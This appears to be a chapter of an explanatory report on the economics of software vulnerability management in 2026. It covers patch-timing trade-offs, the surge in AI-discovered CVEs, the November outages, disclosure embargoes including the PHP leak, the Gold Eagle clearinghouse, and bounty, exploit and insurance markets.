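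Better information doesn't always lead to more protection. *Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation* (Theodorakopoulos, Le Boudec and Baras, 2013) models users who can switch protection on and off, for example by adding or removing a firewall filter. From time to time, each user learns what share of machines is infected. Users switch protection on if they expect to lose more from infection than from protecting themselves, and off if they expect to lose less. The more often they get this update, the higher the long-run level of infection in the model.

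In the model, more frequent news about infection levels can lead to more infection. Users who have just cleaned up an infection start out protected, but they drop their protection and become vulnerable again when they hear that few machines are infected. Frequent news makes them drop it sooner. Suppose an infection lasts ten days on average, each machine contacts another every two days, and protection costs a fifth as much as an infection. Long-run infection in the model is then about 7 per cent if users receive news every hundred days, and 20 per cent if they receive it monthly or more often.

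The result applies only to protection that people can remove. Operators rarely remove a patch, and if everyone installs it, the infection dies out. The model also relies on assumptions about how users behave, not data from real users. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that faster warnings alone are enough, which matters for the many organisations set up to share them.

### When delay is rational

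An operator may have good reason to delay patching a flaw even if it knows about the flaw and would suffer all the damage from an attack. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) describes the trade-off between installing a patch immediately, which closes the flaw but can break the system, and testing it first, which leaves the system exposed for longer.

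Suppose an intrusion would cost a company 1,000 and a faulty patch would cost it 100. If an untested patch has a 2 per cent chance of being faulty, installing it immediately has an expected cost of 2. Testing takes two weeks and finds any fault. If the chance that an attacker uses the flaw against the company in that time is 0.1 per cent, waiting has an expected cost of 1 and is the better choice. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance of an attack rises to 5 per cent, waiting has an expected cost of 50, and the company should install the patch immediately.

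These invented numbers leave out the costs to everyone else. If an intrusion would also cost the company's partners 2,000, the full cost of waiting in the first case is 3, and installing the patch at once is better for the group. But outages hurt outsiders too, so externalities are not always an argument for faster patching. Technical trouble at JPMorgan Chase in November 2026 caused delays at several other large American banks, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

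Operators also have a reason to let others install a patch first, because its faults show up once somebody installs it. If most operators wait for this reason, the faults show up later and everyone waits longer.

Inside a company, often no one in particular is responsible for the choice. Observer's account is one adviser's view of the companies he works with, but it is plausible. Security staff have to close vulnerabilities, business managers have to deliver projects on time, and both rely on the same technicians. Each can meet a target by taking technicians' hours from the other, and in most companies no one is responsible for both the security work and the projects.

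### The flood of 2026

Companies have had to make this choice far more often in 2026. By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). In June, forecasters still expected about 66,000 for the whole year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

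Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys (cited in CNA, 2026). Hackaday reports nearly 1,100 for November and more than 1,400 for October. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that one AI model had found.

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI. No single company's programme explains it, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic's Glasswing project with only 442 of the year's vulnerabilities. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, including organisations clearing backlogs and closer attention to open-source software. More organisations can also now issue the official identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities. The number of published vulnerabilities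 therefore measures danger imperfectly, but it is a fair measure of what software makers and operators have to read and sort.

### The outages of November 2026

In the middle of November, a series of outages hit well-known organisations within about a week. Officials and many experts soon suggested that hurried patching was partly to blame. The causes that had been given by early December support this only in part:

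| Organisation | Stated cause | Was it a security patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Software defect, with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity | Not established |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Faulty installation of a router | No |
| United Airlines | Technical problem | Not established |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Not established |
| Apple | Internal update | Not established |
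| National Security Agency (NSA) | Software patch | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |

The FAA's failure stopped departures across the United States for about four hours on 13 November. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights between that Friday and Sunday, according to Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). According to the FAA's preliminary explanation, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, a technician in Arkansas was connecting a new router to a faulty fibre-optic line. He forced the installation through, and the router flooded the network with messages over a backup line. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither account involves a security patch. On 2 December the transportation secretary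 asked his department's inspector general to investigate, as reported in MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

Microsoft's case is unclear. HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*, a second-hand version of an Associated Press story, reports that the defect was in a network fix that Microsoft began to install over the summer. The company did not say what the fix was for.

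Experts disagree about how much this evidence shows. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is "fairly confident" that the push to fix vulnerabilities was the main cause, according to WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*. Vasant Dhar of New York University told ABC News that no one had fully explained anything. Chris Krebs, who used to run CISA, said the available evidence suggested the outages were unconnected.

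Kreps and Krebs could both be right, because overworked technicians can cause separate failures in separate places. But to show that patching caused this cluster, somebody would have to compare it with the number of outages in an ordinary month and find out how often rushed patches fail. The NSA outage is the only one so far that an official has specifically tied to a security patch. That case shows the risk is real, but it is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

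### Whether most flaws need a patch

Gazlay, the CISA official, thinks much of this work is unnecessary. "Most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored," he said in October. He advised agencies to concentrate on systems that face the Internet and on flaws that attackers are known to be using. If he is right, fewer patches are urgent, and operators will less often have to choose between rushing and waiting.

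The counts of exploited vulnerabilities support him. VulnCheck knows of 1,363, about 1.4 per cent of the number published in 2026. The percentage is rough because, as Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) explains, the 1,363 are this year's additions to VulnCheck's catalogue and may include older flaws. The 422 that CyberScoop reports for 2025 covers only flaws published that year, so the two figures don't show that exploitation has tripled. CISA's list contains only about 200 of this year's vulnerabilities.

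Defenders cannot easily know in advance which flaws will matter. Gazlay said his team had used an AI model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only disrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run programs on the machine. An operator that had safely ignored the flaw could no longer do so after that change. Clubic also reports that VulnCheck saw an attempt to exploit a flaw in a supermarket refrigeration controller an hour and forty minutes after the flaw was published.

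That attack was much faster than most. VulnCheck's median time from a vulnerability's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, and it has shortened further since the summer. Most operators therefore still have time to test most patches, but for systems that face the Internet, they need to be able to change their plans within hours.

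## Response teams, alliances and vulnerability disclosure

Operators can change their plans within hours only if somebody quickly tells them what to do, which is the job of computer emergency response teams (CERTs). The first, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, dates from the weeks after the Morris worm.

### What a response team does

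During an outbreak, a CERT collects reports from the sites under attack and checks whether they describe the same program. Its analysts or outside specialists work out how the program gets in. The team then contacts the maker of the vulnerable product and publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and the steps operators can take until a patch exists. Sites no longer each have to work out the attack for themselves, as they did in 1988.

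Many governments now have their own response teams. When news of the PHP flaws leaked in October 2026, CERT-EU, which serves the institutions of the European Union, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to get ready to patch immediately. CERT-EU also advised those that could not to consider disconnecting their Internet-facing applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Such a warning helps even before a patch is available, because operators can find their affected servers and have technicians ready.

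An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) does similar work for a single industry, such as banking or electricity. Members report attacks to the centre, which can remove the victim's name and pass the technical details to the others. A bank may tell other banks things it would never publish. The centre's analysts also know what equipment the industry uses, so they can tell members whether a new flaw matters to them. But worms don't stay within one industry, and an ISAC does little for companies that haven't joined.

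### The Conficker Working Group

Sometimes defenders have to act together as well as share information. The best-known case is Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. It switched off Windows updates and anti-virus software on the machines it infected, which made them hard to repair. Within months it had spread to millions of computers, and nobody knew what its author planned to do with them.

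The author needed a way to send orders to these machines. A fixed web address would have been easy to shut down, so Conficker used generated domain names:

1. Every day, each infected machine ran the same calculation on the date and produced the same list of 250 meaningless domain names.
2. The machine tried to contact the names on the list.
3. The author could run the calculation in advance, register one of the names and put new instructions there.
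4. The worm accepted only instructions with the author's digital signature, so nobody else could take it over.

Researchers analysed the worm's code and learned to calculate the lists too. At first they registered the names before the author could. This was expensive, and in February 2009 about two dozen technology companies, along with universities and institutes, formed the Conficker Working Group. They worked with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the Internet's domain names, and with the registries that keep the master lists for endings such as .com and .org. The registries blocked the names or directed them to the researchers' servers, where the researchers could count the infected machines that connected. Microsoft offered a reward of $250,000 for help in catching the author.

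The author then made blocking much harder. Before the end of March, researchers identified a version that could generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, under more than a hundred endings. Many of these endings were country codes, so the group had to persuade national registries around the world to cooperate within weeks. Each infected machine tried 500 of these names a day. If the group missed one name and the author registered it, each machine had a 1 per cent chance of finding it that day, so about 10,000 out of a million infected machines would receive the new instructions. Those machines could then pass the instructions on, because the new version also let infected machines communicate directly with one another.

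The direct connections gave the worm a way around the blocked names. In April another version reached machines that already had the worm. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, this version removed itself on 3 May but left the network of direct connections in place.

The Department of Homeland Security paid for a consultancy's study of the group's work, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* reports that nearly everyone interviewed for the study thought the blocking had succeeded. Many of them had presumably taken part in the effort, and the April version of the worm shows that its author never lost all contact with the infected machines. Still, the botnet never carried out the large attack that many had feared.

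The Conficker Working Group's biggest failure was that it couldn't clean the infected computers, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. It also never identified the worm's author. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reports that millions of machines still had the worm when the study came out in January 2011.

The results probably differed because of how many parties had to cooperate. Blocking required the agreement of about a hundred registries, which a small group could telephone, while cleaning required action from millions of owners, most of whom had noticed nothing wrong. ICANN considered trust critical to the cooperation, and trust is much easier to build among a hundred organisations than among millions of strangers.

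### Automatic alerts

The Conficker group had weeks to recruit registries, but against a worm as fast as Slammer, computers would have to alert one another automatically. Anagnostakis, Greenwald and colleagues designed an algorithm for this in *COVERAGE*.

Each participating computer, or host, can watch its traffic for patterns typical of a suspected worm and block any traffic that matches. Watching takes computing time, so a host can look for only a limited number of worms at once. It ranks the suspected worms by how fast they seem to be spreading, then goes down the list and decides at random whether to watch for each one, with a higher probability for the faster worms. It stops when it reaches its limit.

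To estimate how far a worm has spread, the host combines four kinds of information, from the most to the least trustworthy:

1. Attacks that it has observed itself.
2. Attacks observed by other hosts that it picked at random and asked.
3. Those hosts' estimates of what is happening elsewhere.
4. Reports from hosts that contacted it without being asked.

The random choice protects against malicious hosts. A few of them can send thousands of false reports, but they can't increase their chance of being picked.

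A host can also test a report before acting on it. Suppose it receives a report that a worm is attacking a quarter of the Internet. It queries twenty hosts at random to check whether they have recently detected an attack. If the report is true, there is an 80 per cent chance that between three and seven of them will answer yes, so a result outside this range casts doubt on the report.

The test works well as long as nearly all hosts are honest. If there is no worm but one host in twenty lies, the false report passes about 8 per cent of the time, rising to about a third if one in ten lies. The test is also weak early in an outbreak, when a quick response is most valuable. When only 1 per cent of hosts have encountered an attack, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the twenty has. A worm that searches widely will be easier to detect because it tries to infect many more machines than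 it succeeds in infecting.

A host that watches for an imaginary worm because of a false alarm has less capacity to watch for real ones, including old worms that are still circulating. An attacker who can set off false alarms can also make the defenders block legitimate traffic. Authenticating hosts doesn't solve this, because a hijacked host still has valid credentials. It can also use the defence system to find out which hosts aren't watching for a particular worm.

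In simulations, COVERAGE always put less effort into watching traffic than a simpler system in which hosts didn't check one another's reports. But it needed many more messages to deal with fast worms, which Anagnostakis and colleagues consider unavoidable if it is to resist false alarms. They also assumed that a filter for each worm would be available once somebody had detected it. It seems sensible to let computers start watching for a worm on weak evidence, since that is easy to reverse, but to require more evidence before they block anything.

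### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Much of the coordination against worms happens before there is a worm. When researchers find a flaw, they usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the product's maker privately and publishing the flaw after a patch exists or a deadline has passed. There are four stages:

1. **Report.** The researcher tells the maker, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the maker doesn't answer or the flaw affects many products.
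2. **Embargo.** Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the maker confirms it and writes a patch. Other companies that distribute the software may get advance notice.
3. **Patch.** The maker releases the corrected version.
4. **Publication.** The parties describe the flaw, ideally on the day of the patch, so that operators know why they need it.

Each flaw also gets a number from a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The two PHP flaws, for example, are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. The numbers let researchers, software makers and operators confirm they are discussing the same flaw. An authorised organisation can reserve a number during the embargo. The system depends on the quality of the entries, which has become harder to maintain as the number of flaws has risen sharply in 2026. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has published a plan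 to improve it. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck objects that the plan sets no measurable targets, such as an acceptable error rate, according to ITPro's *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program*.

### Whether to set deadlines

CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the report, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days for a patch. The argument for such deadlines is that a software maker can otherwise put off a patch indefinitely, since its users bear most of the losses. A small group of PHP's maintainers had known about one bug for two years before it became public, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). This shows what can happen without a deadline, though a deadline would have helped only if somebody had recognised how dangerous the bug was.

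The argument against deadlines is that publishing a flaw before the patch is ready hurts users more than the maker, because attackers learn about a flaw that operators can't yet fix. Some patches take a long time for good reasons. Hackaday describes a 16-year-old flaw in code used by nearly every maker of PC firmware (the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads). Each maker has to adapt the fix to its own products. Volunteers who maintain free software may also lack the time to meet a deadline someone else set.

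How long an embargo should last depends largely on how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each week that one of them does. After a 13-week embargo, the chance that an attacker has it is about 12 per cent, so waiting for a good patch is fairly safe. If AI tools raise the weekly chance to 10 per cent, an attacker has the flaw by week 13 with a probability of 75 per cent, compared with 34 per cent by week four. Better tools for finding flaws are therefore an argument for shorter embargoes, but they also give makers more flaws to fix at once. A short deadline that the researcher can extend for a maker who is making progress seems like a reasonable compromise.

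### How the PHP embargo broke

An embargo relies on every participant keeping the information secret. Participants mark their messages with one of four Traffic Light Protocol labels, which have no legal force. Red limits a message to named recipients, amber to an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, and green to a trusted community, while clear allows sharing with anyone.

In October 2026 two embargoes failed within a week. One ended when a batch of flaws in Linux went to a public mailing list instead of a private one. The other covered flaws in PHP, which is used by about 70 per cent of the websites whose programming language is known.

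On 20 October a consultant posted the identifying numbers of the two flaws on the forum Hacker News, along with the affected versions and a warning that attackers could take over servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic by accidentally breaking the PHP*, the consultant later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, and that she had heard this from her own contact. People had passed on the information without the restriction. There were other leaks too.

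Some people who knew more then made matters worse. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* criticises a researcher who published a demonstration of the attack before the patch. Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, released its corrected PHP more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended this by citing reports that attacks had already begun. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the official patch. But Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that these reports don't hold up and that Chainguard made the wrong decision.

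Secrecy mostly protected attackers if they were already using the flaws, but if they weren't, the early release showed them where to look. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* points out that even a filter on a large network can reveal a flaw, because attackers can test which requests it blocks. That technical point is sound, although Akamai and Fastly sell this kind of protection and compete with some of the companies they criticise. The evidence for early attacks looks weak, since researchers were still struggling to demonstrate a complete attack at the end of October.

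The PHP team had reserved the right to publish early if details leaked or attacks began. It seems better to leave that decision to the team than to each participant, because a company that releases a fix early protects its own customers but exposes everyone else's.

AI makes embargoes harder to keep. Researchers found the PHP flaws with AI tools, and others with similar tools could have found them during the embargo. A leak also does more harm now that exploits can follow within hours. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, argues that the speed of AI can't override the need for a process based on people and trust. She is probably right, since people still have to decide whom to tell. But they will have to decide faster and may have to tell fewer people.

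### Project Glasswing

Another way to help defenders is to give them a "defender head start", a period in which only vetted defenders may use a new capability. The hope is that they can find and patch software flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic used Project Glasswing to give a coalition of companies early access to Mythos, a model that is strong at finding such flaws, while keeping it from the public.

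TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* reports that the model found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month, some of them decades old. VulnCheck credits the project with only 442 published vulnerabilities. Many of the rest may still be waiting for a patch. Companies can also fix flaws in their own online services without publishing them, and some published entries may not credit the project. A head start is meant to get machines patched before attackers find the flaws, and neither figure measures how many were.

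The main weakness is that flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Open-source developers, many of them volunteers, were already struggling with the volume of AI-generated reports, and a head start helps them little if they can't write the patches in time. Companies outside the coalition also have to rely on its members to pass on what they find.

No single company can decide how long the head start lasts. OpenAI has its own coalition, Daybreak, and by October one of its models had helped find the PHP flaws. In June the US government forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline over security worries, then relaxed the order some weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

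### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI models find. It is supposed to check reports, remove duplicates, decide which flaws need a patch first and stop teams from searching the same software. An executive order of 2 June had directed the Treasury Secretary to set it up in consultation with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency and CISA, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

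The Treasury therefore leads Gold Eagle, but several organisations share the work:

| Organisation | Role |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Houses the clearinghouse and leads it |
| CISA | Helps to run it and coordinates disclosure |
| Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War | Supports it and takes part in its management |
| CERT/CC | Built VINCE, the platform that receives the reports, and reviews reports |
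| AI companies and infrastructure operators | Take part voluntarily |

When Gold Eagle started, the government did not say who ran it day to day or which companies had joined, according to Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026). Anthropic has said it would take part. CISA explained in August that reports meeting its requirements open a case in VINCE, and that Gold Eagle supplements existing disclosure programmes. In September, CISA moved its own reporting to a new version of VINCE that it controls directly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026).

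It is hard to tell what Gold Eagle has achieved, because the government doesn't appear to have published how many cases it has handled or how many patches have resulted. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking reports. MeriTalk reports that Jay Gazlay of CISA said on 28 October that it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases.

In August, a month after the launch, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that coordinated searching "only works on the people inside the tent", since researchers elsewhere will search whatever they like. She also doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months, by which time many attackers would have found the same flaws.

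Moussouris also worried that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals. In November intruders got into some systems at FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that holds sensitive financial records, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. No report links the breach to Gold Eagle, whose intake platform is outside the Treasury, so the breach is weak evidence of how safe the clearinghouse is.

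Others objected to the Treasury's leadership. Researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and also know CISA, but the Treasury has no such relationships. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor thought that private companies were already coordinating well and that the government should instead restore CISA's staff and partnerships. The Linux Foundation and Chainguard, among others, had set up their own programmes. Lorenc hoped they would all cooperate and expected "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Two months later his company released the PHP fix early, which suggests that such an order would be hard to keep to.

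Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that protects them from liability when they share threat information, and the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that without clearer protection, companies might not report flaws they hadn't fixed.

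Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether Gold Eagle addresses the right problem. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said federal agencies were already missing deadlines to fix flaws that CISA knew attackers were using. A clearinghouse doesn't supply technicians to install patches and can't order anyone to install them.

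Even sceptics saw some use for Gold Eagle. Lorenc thought that telling people about a flaw and how to respond was an important role for the government, which knows more than most companies about what foreign spies are after. Gold Eagle could also tell users about patches for software that its makers no longer support. This seems the most promising part of the plan, because it would help the operators with the least information. Moussouris advised the government to record a baseline at once, so that people could later judge whether the clearinghouse had helped.

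## What markets do and fail to do

A company with enough money can hire the technicians that a clearinghouse can't supply. In the second quarter of 2026, soon after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, Bank of America brought in its 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff, according to ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. JPMorgan Chase had hundreds of people doing similar work full time, its chief executive says in TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* (2026).

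The argument that markets respond fastest rests on cases in which companies acted quickly. Companies know what an outage or a theft would cost them, and they can act without anyone else's agreement. When the PHP fixes came out on 21 October, the Swiss building-materials company Holcim took its website offline at about 9:30 p.m. and restored it, patched, before midnight, according to Head Topics' *AI Cyberattacks Surge as Companies Invest in AI Defense* (2026). The web host Ionos had already begun patching around the clock after a spike in flaws in July. But some companies respond only after a loss. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance promised to spend more on detecting attacks after hackers stole $6.3 billion.

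### Spending since April 2026

Investors expect security companies to benefit from the flood of flaws. Between 7 April, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, and the middle of November, CrowdStrike's shares rose about 124 per cent and Palo Alto Networks' about 100 per cent, according to International Business Times' *Patchpocalypse* (2026). Palo Alto Networks (2026) also reported revenue of $3.44 billion for the quarter to 31 October, 39 per cent more than a year earlier.

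Some of Palo Alto Networks' growth comes from buying other companies. In the quarter it reported in June, revenue rose 31 per cent to $3 billion, but $388 million of that came from two acquisitions, according to *Palo Alto Networks-Aktie trotzdem leichter* (2026). Without them, revenue would have risen about 14 per cent.

Forecasts for the whole market have barely moved. In September 2025, before Mythos, the research firm Gartner expected worldwide security spending of $244 billion in 2026 (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, *Forecast*, 2025). A year later it expected $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog (2026). Sales at large security companies are growing faster than that forecast implies. Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner's 12.7% forecast* (2026) puts median sales growth at 17 listed companies at 17.3 per cent.

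Surveys of buyers disagree about whether security budgets are growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (2026) reports that the advisory firm IANS interviewed 500 American security executives and found that the median budget had not grown and 55 per cent of budgets were flat or lower. In Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), 97 per cent of 201 security leaders said their budgets had risen. The IANS survey seems more believable because it is larger and fits Gartner's small revision. The surge in spending is probably real but concentrated in companies that can afford it, such as large banks.

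None of these figures shows that machines are safer. Bank of America did not disclose how many flaws it had found or patched, and the $200 million or more it added to its quarterly expenses also covered anti-money-laundering work, according to Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities*. Cognizant found that 83 per cent of organisations had suffered an AI-related security incident, but it asked about incidents over two years and budgets over one, so many of the incidents may have happened before the extra spending. Kara Sprague, who runs the bug-bounty company HackerOne, argues in IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* (2026) that technology as a whole is less secure than it was a year ago. Her company profits from that worry, but she plausibly reasons that companies are adding AI-written code and AI agents faster than they can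 secure them, on top of old systems full of flaws.

It is also unclear how long companies will need to spend this much. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, expects the work to shrink because a company that has patched its old flaws has fewer left. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Global Security Mag that the work never ends because software changes constantly. Hendrix and Faler report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that the surge in patches had peaked. Moynihan is probably right about old code that nobody changes, while Strand is probably right about code that people still change. A study of the unchanged core of FreeBSD, a version of Unix, found that the rate at which people disclosed new flaws fell over six years.

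### The market for lemons

Extra spending does little good if buyers can't tell which products are secure. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore apply the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars to this problem. Suppose a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which are which, but the buyers don't. A buyer might offer the average value, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Only lemons remain on sale, and the price falls to about $1,000.

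The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a secure version of a program costs its maker $30 more per copy and saves each buyer an average of $50 in losses from attacks. If buyers could recognise it, they would pay up to $50 extra, and the maker could earn up to $20 more per copy. If they can't, and they think half the programs on sale are secure, they will pay at most $25 extra for any of them. A careful maker then loses $5 on each copy, while a careless rival collects the $25 without spending the $30. Careful makers stop producing secure versions, buyers notice that average security has fallen and stop paying extra, and each sale misses the $20 gain that a secure copy would have produced.

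Software buyers often don't know how good a product is and, unlike people selling used cars, the sellers often don't know either. Pressure from faster rivals and customers' demand for new features make it rational, as Anderson and Moore put it, to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The maker of a new operating system also has to attract other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes those programs harder to write.

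The lemons argument explains why security is poor at the time of sale, but buyers can learn later, so makers also have a reputation to protect, as Microsoft did. This pressure is strongest on a company with many repeat customers and well-publicised failures, and weaker on the maker of an obscure refrigeration controller. AI may also help large buyers, who can now search a product for flaws before buying it. A small business probably can't do that, and finding no flaws doesn't prove there are none.

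Rainer Böhme suggested letting traders put a price on a program's security through pairs of contracts. One contract pays out if nobody finds a flaw in the program by a given date, and the other pays out if somebody does. If the first contract pays $100 and trades at $70, traders think there is roughly a 70 per cent chance that nobody will find a flaw by that date. Because AI tools now find flaws in so much old software, such a contract would have to specify how serious a flaw must be to count.

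### Bounties and exploit sales

People who find a serious software flaw can sell it in two markets. Through bug bounties, software makers pay for reports of flaws so that they can patch them. In the grey market, brokers such as Zerodium and Crowdfense buy working exploits and usually resell them to governments, which need the flaws to stay unpatched.

Halstead and Righetti collected prices for what they call elite exploits, which work against widely used software, require no action by the user and give the attacker extensive control.

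| Buyer | Product | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Report of an attack that takes full control of a recent device and survives a restart | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Google | Report of a comparable attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones | $1 million |
| Grey-market brokers | Elite exploit | $1 million to $9 million |
| Customers of spyware companies | Infection of one device, including the spyware | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |

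The gap is narrower than the table suggests, at least for iPhones. Apple announced in October 2025 that it would double its top reward to $2 million and that bonuses could raise the total payout above $5 million.

A gap remains because software makers pay to avoid damage to themselves, while spy agencies pay for access to their targets. Neither price includes the harm to everyone else. Halstead and Righetti think that EternalBlue, the exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya, would plausibly fetch about $10 million today. That is a thousandth of the damage they estimate NotPetya did, so a government could afford to pay far more than Apple or Google to get such a flaw patched.

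Bounties can be useful even if they pay less than the grey market. A researcher who reports a flaw to the software's maker has a legal buyer and can take public credit. The resulting patch can also make other people's exploits worthless, but only if people tend to find the same flaws. Eric Rescorla argued that in a program with very many flaws, removing one hardly reduces an attacker's chance of finding another. But Andy Ozment found that researchers often rediscover the same flaws in FreeBSD. The more AI tools converge on the same flaws, the more useful each bounty should be.

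Higher bounties have limits, since governments can raise their offers too. A maker also has to buy every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Anderson and Moore mention another worry, that rewards attract people who would not otherwise have looked for flaws, some of whom may sell to the wrong buyer. Large bounties also don't guarantee results. In 2016 Google's Project Zero offered $200,000 for a way to take over Android phones knowing only the phone number and email address, and after six months it had received no viable entries.

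The exploit trade has its own lemons problem. Sellers often exaggerate how reliable an exploit is, and a buyer who tests it before paying has already learned the secret. The Shadow Brokers met this distrust in 2016 when they tried to auction the tools they had stolen from the National Security Agency. They wanted $560 million and received bids of about $1,000. Bidders had to pay in advance, with no refund if they lost, and couldn't be sure what they would get. The group did not reveal that it had EternalBlue until it gave the exploit away in April 2017, so the low bids are weak evidence of what that exploit was worth.

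Exploit prices are still a useful measure of security, because they reflect how hard a product is to break into. Crowdfense's highest offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million, and many experts attribute the rise to better-defended products. If AI makes elite exploits easy to write, their price should fall, which would give defenders an early warning.

### What insurers can and can't price

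Insurance could reward security more directly. A firm with a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $1 million costs its insurer $20,000 a year on average. If faster patching halves that chance, the insurer can take $10,000 off the premium, and the firm gains if the patching costs less than that. Because insurers see claims from many firms, they should also gradually learn which precautions work.

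But an insurer can't easily check how carefully a firm patches its software after buying a policy, and a firm that expects compensation has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard, and Anderson and Moore describe a similar effect in banking. American banks had to refund disputed card payments unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually dismiss complaints about cash machines. The British banks spent more on security yet suffered more fraud, because their staff knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously and became careless.

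Worms create a second problem because they can make many customers claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms like the one above and collects $200 million a year. If their losses are unrelated, about 200 firms will claim each year and hardly ever more than 250. Now suppose the only danger is a worm with a 2 per cent chance each year of hitting all of them. The average loss is the same, but in most years nobody claims, and about once in fifty years the insurer owes $10 billion, or fifty years of premiums. It has to hold a huge reserve, charge much more or refuse to cover worms. In 2006, Anderson and Moore gave this as one reason the cyber insurance market was small. They doubted that even Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made it pay for flaws in its software.

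After the NotPetya worm spread, some insurers tried to avoid paying for such losses by citing war exclusions. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered "all risks", including damage to data. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts, and several governments had blamed the Russian military for the worm. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, finding that the exclusion referred to traditional warfare, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court ruled. The food company Mondelez sued Zurich for similarly refusing a claim of more than $100 million, and settled in 2022.

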